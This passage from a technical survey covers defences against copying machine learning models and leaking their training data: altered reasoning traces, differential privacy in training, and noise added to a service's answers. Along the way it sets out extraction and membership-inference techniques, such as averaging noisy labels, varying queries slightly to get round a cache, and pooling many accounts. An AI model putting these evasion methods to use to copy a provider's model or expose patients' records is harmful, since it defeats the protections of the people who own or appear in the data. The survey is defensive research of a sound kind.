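Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, τ is 1, and λΔ is 0 for the first token and 0.5 for the second. The weights become 0.6 and 0.4 × 1.65 = 0.66, so the second token is now more likely, at 52 per cent. One such change is hardly noticeable, but a trace contains hundreds or thousands of tokens. Calculating Δ requires running the stand-in twice for each token.

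In tests on mathematics problems, students learned less from these traces than from ordinary ones when the original model was equally accurate in both cases. To match the accuracy, the researchers generated the ordinary traces at a higher temperature, which makes the original model's choices more random and lowers its accuracy. A larger λ reduces the student's learning further, but it also makes the original model solve fewer problems, so honest customers again get less accurate answers.

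The copier cannot use an unaltered label instead here, because the alteration is in the text. A copier who can check the final answers, as is often possible in mathematics and programming, can still discard traces that end in a wrong one. Another language model could paraphrase the remaining traces, which might remove the harmful token choices and keep the argument. The defence may also be weaker if the stand-in differs greatly from the student, or if the student starts out as a capable model, which may be harder to mislead. A trace that a customer can follow and check has to contain a sound argument, which a copier can also train on.

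## Differential privacy in training: protecting the data, not the model

Differential privacy (DP) protects the people whose records the developer used to train a model, whereas the defences described so far are meant to stop customers from fooling or copying the model. The DP guarantee still holds if the weights become public, but it covers individual records and does not prevent copying.

### The definition

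Differential privacy is a property of an algorithm, such as a training program, rather than of a finished model. Suppose a company trains its mole classifier many times on the same patients' data, with some random choices in each run, so the weights differ slightly. The company then removes one patient's data and repeats the experiment. If the training program is differentially private, the two collections of weights must be hard to tell apart.

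Formally, an algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If a result has a 10 per cent chance of occurring without the patient's data, an ε of 0.1 allows it at most an 11 per cent chance with the data, while an ε of 2 allows up to 74 per cent. The second number, δ, adds a small allowance to that limit. Demelius, Kern and Trügler (2023) note in *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* that developers typically set δ below one divided by the number of records. A larger δ could permit serious leaks. If δ is one in a million, an algorithm could publish each of a million records with that probability, exposing one person on average, and still satisfy the definition.

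Neighbouring datasets differ in one record, but researchers define that difference in several ways. One dataset may lack a record that the other has, or have a different record or a blank in its place. A guarantee of ε = 2 for adding or removing a record implies only ε = 4 for replacing one, because a replacement is a removal followed by an addition.

The developer also decides what counts as a record, which is called the unit of privacy. If each photograph of a mole is a record, a patient with ten photographs has weaker protection than a patient with one. Demelius and colleagues therefore warn that claiming DP does not by itself ensure substantial protection. A reader needs to know ε, δ and the unit of privacy.

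### One step of private training

Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a random batch of records, averages their gradients and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In 2016 Abadi and colleagues introduced DP-SGD, which limits each record's gradient and adds noise. A step changes the weights *w* to

*w* − η · (1/B) · [Σ clip(*g*ᵢ, C) + σCχ],

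where *g*ᵢ is the gradient for record *i*, B is the batch size and η sets the size of the step. C is the clipping limit, σ is the noise multiplier, and χ is a list of independent random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

The 8-millimetre-wide mole with a border score of 4 and the correct answer "refer" can be one record in a batch of 100.

1. The program calculates a separate gradient for each record. For this mole it consists of nine numbers, including −0.409, −3.27 and −1.64 for the "refer" weights. Its length, the square root of the sum of the nine squares, is 5.13.
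2. The program shortens any gradient longer than C. With C = 1, it divides this one by 5.13, so the three numbers become −0.08, −0.64 and −0.32. Dividing the last two by the first still gives 8 and 4, so clipping alone doesn't hide the patient's measurements.
3. The program adds up the 100 clipped gradients and adds noise to each of the nine totals. With σ = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 1, which is larger than any of this mole's contributions.
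4. The program divides the totals by 100, so the noise on each weight falls to about 0.01. One mole can move the average by at most 0.01. If the 100 gradients mostly agree, however, their average has a length close to 1, and the noise barely affects it.

DP-SGD can therefore learn patterns that many records share while hiding the contribution of each one.

Every step reveals a little more about the records, so a program called a privacy accountant keeps a running total. Simply adding up the ε of each step gives a valid total, but a very pessimistic one. When training makes many passes over the data with σ above about 1, a better approximation, from *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026), is that ε grows in proportion to

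q · √(K · log(1/δ)) / σ,

where q is the chance that a record enters a given batch and K is the number of steps. Four times as many steps therefore double ε instead of quadrupling it. Random batches also help, since an attacker doesn't know which steps used a particular record. In practice, a developer often chooses ε and the length of training first, then has the accountant calculate how much noise to add.

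### What ε means for an attacker

The definition limits every attack on the finished model's training records, including membership inference. Such an attack is a test that answers "member" or "not a member". Its false-positive rate *f* is the share of non-members it wrongly identifies as members, and its true-positive rate *t* is the share of members it identifies correctly. *That which we call private* (2019) uses a result by Hall and colleagues that applies to any such test:

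*t* ≤ e^ε · *f* + δ.

An attacker who wants to be confident needs a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, the true-positive rate can then be at most 7.39 × 0.1, or 0.74 per cent. The attacker could identify about seven in every thousand members while wrongly accusing one in every thousand non-members. If there were equal numbers of members and non-members, about 88 per cent of these accusations could be correct, even though the guarantee keeps them rare.

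With ε = 8, the formula gives 298 per cent, which is no limit at all. A companion inequality applies the definition to the answer "not a member":

1 − *f* ≤ e^ε · (1 − *t*) + δ.

At the same false-positive rate, an ε of 8 caps the attack's true-positive rate at 99.97 per cent, so it seems to allow an almost perfect attack.

These inequalities must hold for every algorithm with a given ε and δ, including the least private. DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, and this often gives much better protection. For a single result with Gaussian noise, the cap is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*f*) + μ), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve and μ is the most that one record can shift the result, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The table compares the caps at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent and δ = 10⁻⁵.

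| ε | Any algorithm | One result with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 7.7% |

A DP-SGD run combines many noisy results from random batches, so a developer has to calculate the cap on an attack's true-positive rate numerically. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) gives an example in which that rate cannot exceed 61 per cent at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. The limit derived from ε and δ alone is looser, so a developer who publishes only those two numbers may make a model look less private than it is.

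### Why a private model can still be copied

None of these limits applies to extraction. DP restricts how much the result of training depends on one record, but someone copying the model wants the result itself. If a doctor wrote down the mole classifier's nine weights from general medical knowledge, without using patient records, the classifier would be perfectly private (ε = 0). Three queries that return logits would still reveal all nine weights.

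Training with DP-SGD doesn't change this. The noise changes the weights that training produces, but the company deploys those noisy weights, and they are what an attacker wants. The program added the noise during training, so it is the same for every query, and an attacker's equations are as exact as before.

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues likewise explain that DP offers no guarantee against extraction because its purpose is to protect the training data, not the model. DP training might make a particular model harder or easier to copy, for example by changing the shape of its decision boundary, but ε does not limit that effect.

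A substitute trained on a DP model's answers can reveal no more about any one patient than the original weights could, because the DP guarantee also covers anything computed from the trained model, including explanations. Demelius and colleagues point out that gradient-based explanations of a model trained with DP-SGD do not weaken the guarantee, although they can still help someone copy the model.

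### Secrets about the whole dataset

DP can also leave a developer's secrets about its data exposed. Suppose a tenth of the mole company's patients came from one clinic, and the company wants to keep that arrangement confidential. Removing one patient hardly changes the clinic's share, so the guarantee doesn't stop the model from revealing that share. Extracting this kind of information is called property inference. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method that recovers the exact fraction of the training data belonging to a chosen group, and report negative results from several attempts to use DP against property inference.

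This limitation is hard to avoid because a useful model has to learn general facts about its data. If the classifier learns that wide, ragged moles are dangerous, anyone who sees such a mole can infer that the patient is at risk, whether or not that patient's records were in the training set.

Protection also weakens when the same secret appears in several records, because an algorithm with a given ε for one record has up to *k* times that ε for a group of *k* records. This affects VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights that Google trained with DP. The report *VaultGemma* (2025) gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is its unit of privacy. Some documents could enter the training data up to seven times, although most sources repeated them fewer than three times. Each copy counts as a separate unit, so a short document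 that appeared seven times would have an ε of up to 14, which allows some probabilities to change by a factor of about a million. A company secret discussed in hundreds of documents would have practically no formal protection.

### What private training costs

VaultGemma is the best-documented example of how much accuracy is lost when a whole language model is trained with DP. Google released the weights in 2025 and called it the largest open model trained from scratch with DP. The VaultGemma team compared it with Gemma 3 1B, a similarly sized Google model trained without DP, and with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

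| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA, questions about social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This seems fair on average, though GPT-2 scored much higher than VaultGemma on HellaSwag. DP may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older data and much of its training recipe. The largest relative loss was on TriviaQA, which depends on recalling specific facts. Many of these facts may appear in only a few training documents.

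Large batches are the main way to reduce the effect of the noise. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. Across a billion weights, the noise in each averaged gradient had a total length of about 4 per cent of the clipping limit. With a batch of 1,024 and the same multiplier, it would have been about 19 times the limit. Even so, noise usually remains the main source of error in the gradients. In *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, the noise's typical size was 37 to 103 times a bound on the error from random sampling in image experiments, and 26 to 192 times in text experiments.

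Large batches require a lot of computation. The VaultGemma run processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips. The team shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens partly to allow larger batches. Calculating a separate gradient for every record also takes extra memory and time, since each of VaultGemma's gradients contains a billion numbers. Demelius and colleagues describe ghost clipping, a method that finds the length of each gradient without storing the gradient itself. Google Research also reports in its announcement, *VaultGemma*, that the noise makes training less stable.

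Google chose the model's size, batch size and number of steps using scaling laws, which predict a model's error from the resources used to train it. For *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), McKenna, Huang and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 noise levels and fitted a formula to the results. They found that the best model for a given amount of computing is usually at least ten times smaller with DP than without it. Configurations chosen with the formula needed 5 to 100 times less computing than baseline configurations with similar privacy and quality.

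McKenna and colleagues also found that extra computing sometimes achieves almost nothing unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε. Clipping and noise limit how much a program can learn from each record, so computing power alone can't always make up for the lost accuracy. The experiments used a fixed batch size of 1,024 and estimated the effect of larger batches from the noise they would produce. In a later test of this approach, a refined version of the formula predicted VaultGemma's final error to within 1 per cent.

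Many developers apply DP only to fine-tuning, the later training that adapts an existing model to a task. This takes much less computation. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has used thousands of machines to privately fine-tune models with several billion weights. In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Amer Sinha of Google presented private fine-tuning as a way for companies to adapt models to their own data. But the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. The VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, because it may already have memorised personal information during its original training.

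A provider that never releases its weights may also get more protection from DP-SGD than it needs. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects that DP-SGD defends against an attacker who holds the weights, while customers of a deployed model see only its outputs. The extra protection becomes valuable if someone steals the weights.

### Rare facts and rare patients

The loss of accuracy can appear as false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They included articles written after the model's original training to test what it had newly learned. They then asked it to write articles on the same subjects and used another language model to check each claim against the Wikipedia article. The figures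 are the average percentage of claims that the Wikipedia article supported.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

With ε = 8, fine-tuning on the AI articles did not measurably improve accuracy. The differences are small, and the difference between ε = 16 and training without DP was not statistically significant for these articles. But human reviewers found the same tendency. Among articles that scored at least 50 per cent, they judged that the source supported 54 per cent of the claims from the model trained without DP but only 32 per cent of those from the model trained with ε = 16.

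Ramesh and colleagues attribute part of the problem to noise spreading the model's probabilities over more possible next words, including wrong ones. They also found that a fact had to appear several times before a private model learned it. The private models often scored better than the non-private one on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, even when they made more false claims, so a developer who checks only perplexity could miss the damage. Fine-tuning with DP did not noticeably harm what GPT-J already knew, but VaultGemma, which Google trained with DP from the beginning, was less accurate than the ordinary Gemma models.

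Rare groups are at a similar disadvantage. Suppose only two moles in a batch of 100 come from patients with an uncommon skin condition. Their clipped gradients can add up to a length of at most 2C, while the noise on each weight may be as large as C. The classifier is also likely to be wrong about these patients at first, which makes their gradients long, and clipping shortens long gradients the most. The classifier can therefore learn to diagnose common moles well and still do badly on rare ones.

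In a survey, Demelius and colleagues report that differential privacy amplifies differences in accuracy between groups. Some researchers use this effect to detect unusual records, because a private model makes larger errors on them. The survey also cites de Oliveira and colleagues, who suggest that better training settings can prevent the disparities. To choose those settings, a developer first needs to measure accuracy for each group, since a good overall average may hide the problem.

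### Auditing the guarantee

The calculated ε is an upper limit on what a correctly written program can leak. An audit attacks the program to find a lower limit. Auditors often add artificial records called canaries to the training data, then try to detect them in the finished model. Suppose an attack identifies half the canaries with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. For a negligible δ, the membership formula then requires e^ε to be at least 50, so ε must be at least 3.9. If the auditor has tested enough canaries to rule out luck, a claim that ε = 2 must be wrong.

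Audits are useful because DP programs are easy to get wrong. *JAX-Privacy* explains that batch selection, clipping, noise and accounting must fit together exactly, while ordinary training software often keeps them separate. A program that clips the average gradient of a batch instead of each record's gradient may run normally and produce a good model, but the calculated ε will be meaningless.

A failed attack is weak evidence of privacy, because a stronger attack might succeed. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers often accept large values of ε, partly because theoretical limits on leakage can be pessimistic; the 2020 US census used 19.61. According to Demelius and colleagues, the gap between these limits and the results of attacks encouraged such choices. The gap might mean that the limits are too cautious or that the attacks were too weak. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for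 Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) cites work by Nasr and colleagues showing that the limits can be tight.

Auditing also used to require a lot of computation, because auditors had to train a model many times. Vassilev and colleagues describe two newer methods that need only one training run. One inserts many canaries at once, and the other adds artificial participants to federated learning. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes a test of how often a sensitive text must appear before an attacker can extract it. The test covers four models, including VaultGemma, and compares ordinary training with clipping alone so that auditors can separate the effect of clipping from that of noise.

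The VaultGemma team tested directly for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. All the non-private Gemma models reproduced some of the text, but the team detected none from VaultGemma, even when it counted near-copies that differed by up to 10 per cent. This is encouraging, although the test would not detect a memorised fact that the model expressed in different words.

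### Random batches and shuffled batches

The calculated ε can also be wrong if the training program doesn't select batches the way the proof assumes. Proofs commonly assume Poisson subsampling, in which each record has the same independent chance of entering every batch, but many programs shuffle the records and go through them in order.

If each record has a 1 per cent chance of entering a batch, Poisson subsampling over 100 batches leaves a given record out about 37 per cent of the time and uses it more than once about 26 per cent of the time. A program that shuffles the data instead uses every record exactly once, so an attacker looking for traces of a record knows that it must have influenced one of the batches. A proof that relies on the extra uncertainty from Poisson subsampling therefore no longer applies, and the program's true ε may be higher than the reported one.

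One reason for shuffling is that Poisson batches vary in size, while chips work most efficiently on batches of a fixed size. VaultGemma used truncated Poisson subsampling, which fills small batches with blanks and discards the surplus from large ones. The hardware had room for 524,288 sequences at each step, slightly more than the average batch, so blanks took up less than 2 per cent of the space. The team reports that data moved through the program about as fast as in ordinary training, so matching the proof's assumption added little overhead at this scale.

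### When private training masks gradients

DP training can also make a model look harder to fool than it is. Tursynbek and colleagues found that some DP settings seemed to improve resistance to adversarial examples. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, suspected that gradient masking explained this result, because the earlier tests had used only attacks that follow the model's gradients.

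Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger trained two small convolutional networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. One was a version of LeNet and the other a custom design like the one in the earlier study. They trained each network for 50 passes over the data in batches of 250, using either ordinary SGD or DP-SGD. They tried noise multipliers of 0, 1.3, 2 and 3 and clipping limits of 1, 3, 5 and 10. For each test, they attacked 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly.

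They used three attacks: PGD; the Boundary Attack, which needs only labels; and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the logits to look for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

The custom network again appeared to benefit from DP when attacked with PGD. With a clipping limit of 10 and a noise multiplier of 2 or 3, the attack's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100 per cent, even with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel allowed. In LeNet, the attack succeeded fully at every setting once it had enough steps, and the network trained without DP was the most resistant.

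The other two attacks showed that the custom network only seemed resistant. In the table, "labels" is the Boundary Attack's success rate when the total change to an image has a length of at most 1, calculated like the length of a gradient. "Change" is the length of the change the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to succeed on every image, so a smaller number means a weaker network.

| Clipping limit and noise multiplier | Custom: labels | Custom: change | LeNet: labels | LeNet: change |
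|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 19.1% | 1.20 | 27.5% | 1.21 |
| 10, no noise | 17.0% | 1.38 | 41.2% | 1.12 |
| 1, noise 2 | 22.6% | 1.31 | 36.3% | 1.04 |
| 10, noise 1.3 | 86.9% | 0.45 | 57.2% | 0.83 |
| 10, noise 2 | 98.3% | 0.29 | 65.2% | 0.63 |
| 10, noise 3 | 93.6% | 0.50 | 91.5% | 0.15 |

The custom networks that had resisted PGD were among the easiest to fool using labels alone. They were also the most vulnerable to adversarial examples made on other networks. Examples transferred well between private networks, and better from ordinary networks to private ones than the reverse.

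Boenisch and colleagues then examined the gradients. In one layer of the custom network, the gradients ranged from about −10 to 10 after ordinary training and from about −200 to 200 after private training. Privately trained networks also had more gradients of exactly zero.

The researchers also produced masking deliberately, by training three more custom networks with a noise multiplier of 2 and clipping limits of 5, 6 and 7. PGD's success again levelled off, while the Boundary Attack succeeded on 95.3, 80.7 and 82.7 per cent of images, compared with 19.1 per cent for the ordinary network. The Carlini–Wagner attack eventually succeeded on every image, but it needed changes of 1.34, 1.64 (for the network with a limit of 6) and 1.82, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary network. This attack therefore also made the masked networks look stronger than they were.

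The results of Boenisch and colleagues show that DP training can make networks less robust at some settings, a narrower claim than their conclusion that it makes networks less robust in general. In DP-SGD, the amount of noise is the noise multiplier times the clipping limit, while ε depends on the multiplier and not on the limit. Networks trained with a multiplier of 2 and limits of 1 and 10 therefore have the same privacy guarantee, yet the Boundary Attack fooled the custom network on 22.6 per cent of images with the limit at 1 and 98.3 per cent with the limit at 10. At the lower limit, the custom network was about as robust as the one trained without DP. The large failures came from adding ten times as much noise without changing the size of the training steps, and a developer could avoid them without weakening the privacy guarantee.

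The study covers only two small networks and one simple image dataset, so its figures may not apply to larger models. It still gives developers a reason to test models trained with differential privacy against attacks that use only labels.

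## Differential privacy noise added to a model's answers

DP training adds noise only while the model's weights are being set, and it leaves the finished model as easy to copy as any other. Some researchers have therefore used DP against copying by adding noise to the answers a service returns. This noise has to hide the model's decision boundary instead of its training records.

### The boundary layer

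Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, started from the observation that attackers who see only labels send many queries close to the decision boundary, while most honest queries fall further away. They proposed a boundary differentially private layer, a program that sits between a two-label model and its customers and handles each query as follows:

1. If the same input has already received a noisy answer, the layer returns that answer again.
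2. Otherwise it runs the model and tests whether the input is near the boundary. It adds a distance Δ to each input value in turn, then subtracts it, and checks whether any of these changes produces the other label.
3. If no change does, the layer returns the true label. If one does, the input lies in the "boundary-sensitive zone", and the layer flips the label with a set probability and stores the result.

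Suppose the mole service returns only "check again" or "refer", so its boundary is the line 4*d* + 3*b* = 40, and Δ is 0.5. A mole 8 millimetres wide with a border score of 4 still gets "refer" after each of the four changes, so the doctor gets the true answer. A mole 7.3 millimetres wide with the same border score would get "check again" at 6.8 millimetres, so the service adds noise to its answer. For moles with a border score of 4, the zone runs from 6.5 to 7.5 millimetres.

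The test can take two extra runs of the model for every input value. That means 4 runs for a mole described by two values, and 6,144 for a small colour photograph with 3,072 values. The layer can reduce the number of runs by checking only a sample of the values.

Inside the zone, the probability of flipping the label is

1/2 − √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε).

Zheng and colleagues ran their main experiments with ε = 0.01, for which the formula gives 0.465. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) reports 0.48 for the same setting, but that value corresponds to an ε of about 0.003. The original formula defines the layer, so 0.465 is correct.

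### What becomes indistinguishable

The guarantee concerns pairs of queries. Take any two inputs in the zone with true labels y₁ and y₂, and let A(y₁) and A(y₂) be the answers the customer receives. The layer satisfies ε-boundary differential privacy if

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] ≤ e^ε.

With ε = 0.01, an attacker who gets "refer" for two moles in the zone can put the odds that they share a true label at only 1.01 to 1. This assumes the attacker started with no idea where the boundary was. An attacker who already knew that two almost identical moles probably have the same label still knows it after seeing the answers.

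The boundary layer's guarantee compares two queries to a single finished model, whereas the guarantee from DP training compares two training sets that differ in one record. If one patient's record changed the model's label for an input outside the zone, the layer would always return the changed label, so no finite ε limits what the answers can reveal about that patient. The layer also leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not protect a model whose file has been stolen.

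The two kinds of ε are also on different scales. A single noisy answer at ε = 0.01 is right with probability 0.535, or odds of 1.15 to 1. In the usual definition of DP, applied to one label, those odds correspond to an ε of about 0.14.

### How much it slowed copying

Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on two public datasets. Mushrooms has 8,124 records of edible and poisonous mushrooms, and Adult has 48,842 census records labeled by whether the person earns more than $50,000. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with 20 hidden neurons. The copier searched for the boundary along lines between inputs with different labels, then trained a substitute with the same design as the target.

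With Δ = 1/8 and inputs scaled to between −1 and 1, the layer reduced the copy's agreement with the original on inputs inside the zone by up to 12 percentage points. After 20,000 queries, more than 80 per cent of answers were still truthful in every case except the logistic regression on Adult. At the same overall level of copying, agreement inside the zone was 5 to 7 points lower when the noise was concentrated near the boundary than when it was spread evenly.

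The width of the zone affected agreement more than ε did. Widening the zone from 1/64 to 1/8 lowered agreement by up to 12 points, whereas cutting ε from 0.64 to 0.01 lowered it by at most 4.

Zheng, Ye and colleagues later extended the layer to models with more than two labels and tested it on image classifiers in *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*. For a query inside the zone, the layer finds the nearest competing label and chooses at random between that and the true one. When a copier sent randomly chosen images, the copy's agreement with the original model fell by only 1.5 points on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, because the images seldom landed in the zone and the copier got mostly true labels. When the copier selected images near the boundary, agreement fell by 4 points on the digits and 2.7 on CIFAR-10.

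The researchers acknowledge that the test for closeness may behave unexpectedly with thousands of input values. They also say the layer can't stop attacks that use probabilities, because it alters only labels.

### Asking again, and asking nearby

If the layer drew fresh noise every time, an attacker could send the 7.3-millimetre mole repeatedly and take the majority label. The table shows how many answers the attacker would need to be 95 per cent confident that the majority label is right.

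| ε | Chance of a false answer in the zone | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46.5% | about 540 |
| 0.1 | 38.8% | about 50 |
| 0.64 | 22.2% | 7 |
| 1 | 16.0% | 5 |

For small ε the number is roughly 5.4/ε, so halving ε only doubles the attacker's work. (A flip probability of 0.48 would have raised the first figure to about 1,700, which is why the discrepancy matters.)

The cache in step 1 blocks this attack, since 540 copies of one query all get the same answer. But it only matches exact repeats. A mole 7.3001 millimetres wide is a new query with new noise, and it almost certainly has the same true label. Even if the service rounded both measurements to the nearest hundredth before checking the cache, a square a quarter of a unit on each side would still contain about 625 different moles. A square that size fits inside the zone on the "refer" side of the boundary, so an attacker could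 take the majority answer across all the moles in it.

Zheng and colleagues say that an attacker cannot locate the boundary within the zone "no matter how many queries" they send. The pairwise guarantee doesn't establish this, because it limits what two answers reveal and doesn't directly cover 540 answers. In their experiments, agreement stopped rising after 5,000 to 20,000 queries, which they interpret as a theoretical upper limit. However, the copier in those experiments used an existing attack that treated every label as correct. An attacker who knew about the noise could average it out.

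The noise can also reveal the boundary, and stronger noise makes the edges of the zone easier to see. At ε = 0.01, ten slightly different moles inside the zone would receive a mixture of labels 99.8 per cent of the time, while ten moles just outside it would all get the same label. An attacker who keeps the border score at 4 can therefore find that the answers become erratic at 6.5 millimetres and consistent again at 7.5, and place the boundary halfway between, at 7.

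In a variant from the later article, the probability of a flip falls gradually with distance from the boundary, so there are no sharp edges. With the settings in the article's main test, the probability is 50 per cent at the boundary, 36 per cent at a distance of Δ and 30 per cent at 2Δ. For logistic regression, the variant reduced agreement by up to 4 points more than the original layer. An attacker can still find the boundary by looking for where the answers are most random, but this takes more queries. Honest customers also get some false answers about inputs far from the boundary.

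### Query flooding

In *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) combined averaging with the equation solving used to copy simple models. Copying a model with *n* inputs takes *n* + 1 different queries. The attacker sends each query many times, averages the answers to remove the noise, and solves for the weights.

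The attacks targeted three logistic regressions protected by the boundary layer, trained on Mushrooms, Iris (a small dataset of flower measurements) and Bank. Copies made with 1,000 queries agreed with the originals on 61 to 67 per cent of inputs, and copies made with 20,000 queries agreed on 88 per cent for every dataset.

Later the same year, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) made the attack adaptive in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*. The attacker estimates how uncertain each average still is and doubles the number of copies until the uncertainty is small enough. A neural network's parameters cannot be recovered by solving a few equations, so the attacker trains a substitute on the cleaned answers. Yan and colleagues tested logistic regressions and neural networks on four datasets, ranging from 401 records with 5 inputs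 to 8,124 records with 112. Agreement exceeded 80 per cent on all four, close to the level without any defence. They also mention a rate near 90 per cent, which they attribute to Zheng and colleagues' experiments.

These results are weaker evidence against the original layer than they seem. Both teams set ε to 1, at which five answers are enough to recover a label, whereas Zheng and colleagues used 0.01. The attack also sends exact copies of a query, and the original cache would have given every copy the same answer. Agreement rose with the number of copies, which suggests that the version under attack drew fresh noise each time. Oliynyk and colleagues write that query flooding "broke" the layer, whereas Demelius and colleagues more carefully report that it fails against a later extraction attack "without caching". Li and colleagues dismiss blocking repeated queries as impractical, but a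 cache still answers them. An attacker could probably get around the cache by varying each copy slightly, although neither team reports testing this.

### Budgets that shrink as the attacker learns

Both teams blame the fixed ε and propose changing it from query to query. Li and colleagues sort queries into random groups, calculate a different amount of noise for each group, and add it to both the input and the answer. Copies of their protected logistic regressions agreed with the originals only about half the time, no better than guessing between two labels, while the service remained about 86 per cent accurate. But noise of varying strength can still average out if its errors cancel, so the defence also needs testing against attackers who know how it works.

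Yan and colleagues tie ε to an estimate of how much a customer has already learned. A monitor compares each query and its answer with the model's training data and subtracts whatever overlaps with earlier queries. If the estimated leakage so far is L and the provider's limit is L_t, the next answer gets

εᵢ = √(p(L_t − L)), with p = 9ε²/(4L_t³),

where ε is the total budget. In their example L_t is 10 and ε is 20/3, so p is 0.1. A new customer's first answer gets an ε of 1, and under the boundary layer's formula 16 per cent of answers near the boundary would be false. When the leakage reaches 7.5 the next ε is 0.5 and the share of false answers is 25 per cent. At 9.9 they are 0.1 and 39 per cent.

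With a total budget of 1, this method kept the accuracy of stolen copies between 50 and 60 per cent under query flooding. The protected service's own accuracy ranged from about 84 to 96 per cent, depending on the budget and the leakage limit. Yan and colleagues say their method mainly slows the attack and does not eliminate it.

The method also relies on the monitor's estimate being accurate. In one test on a spam filter, the monitor estimated extraction at 61 per cent when it had reached 70. An older monitoring method estimated it at 29 per cent.

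### When the budget runs out

A provider that sets a limit on total leakage has to decide what happens when customers reach it. Suppose the limit is a total ε of 10 and each noisy answer costs 0.01. After 1,000 such answers the budget is gone, and the provider has three options:

- It can stop answering, which is what Yan and colleagues' procedure does. Honest customers who ask many questions lose the service too.
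- It can add more noise to make the budget last. Spreading a total of 10 over a million answers leaves 0.00001 for each, so 49.9 per cent of them would be false and the service might as well toss a coin.
- It can raise the limit or start a new budget every month. The service stays useful, but the total no longer restricts what a patient attacker learns.

Better accounting can make a privacy budget last longer, as it does in DP training. But training ends after a planned number of steps, while a successful service receives queries for as long as it operates.

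Colluding accounts make the problem worse. If each customer has a separate budget and cache, colluders can use 540 accounts to query the same mole once each and take the majority label. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported used about 24,000 accounts. A cache and budget shared by all customers would prevent this, but then one heavy user could exhaust the budget for everyone, and a rival could do so on purpose. Zheng and colleagues made the same objection to monitoring, arguing that counting all customers' queries together leads to false alarms and to ending the service early. Yan and colleagues consider collusion mainly a matter for the design of the service and do not resolve it.

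### Private counterfactual explanations

A provider can also apply DP to the explanations that accompany its answers, such as counterfactuals, which reveal points near the decision boundary to someone copying the model. In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano generated counterfactuals with a neural network trained much as in DP-SGD, with a clipping limit of 1 and a noise multiplier of 3.

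The copier knew nothing about the training data, sent up to 1,000 random inputs and trained a small network on the model's answers. The table shows the range of percentage agreement between the copy and the original as the number of queries rose.

| Dataset | No explanations | Private counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit (loan risk) | 57–79 | 60–83 |
| Credit card fraud | 60–81 | 63–82 |
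| California housing | 59–75 | 59–68 |

With ordinary counterfactuals, the copier reached 82 per cent on the loan data after only 50 queries and 90 per cent on the fraud data after 100. Private counterfactuals removed most of this advantage. On the housing data, the copier did worse with them than with no explanations, perhaps because it trained on misleading examples.

This is DP in its usual sense, since it limits what the generator reveals about any one training record. That guarantee doesn't cover copying, which became harder only because the noise made the counterfactuals less informative. The noise also made them worse for honest customers. The classifier was trained without DP, so its predictions can still reveal who was in the data, and a copier can use those predictions without the counterfactuals.

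### Why language models are a harder case

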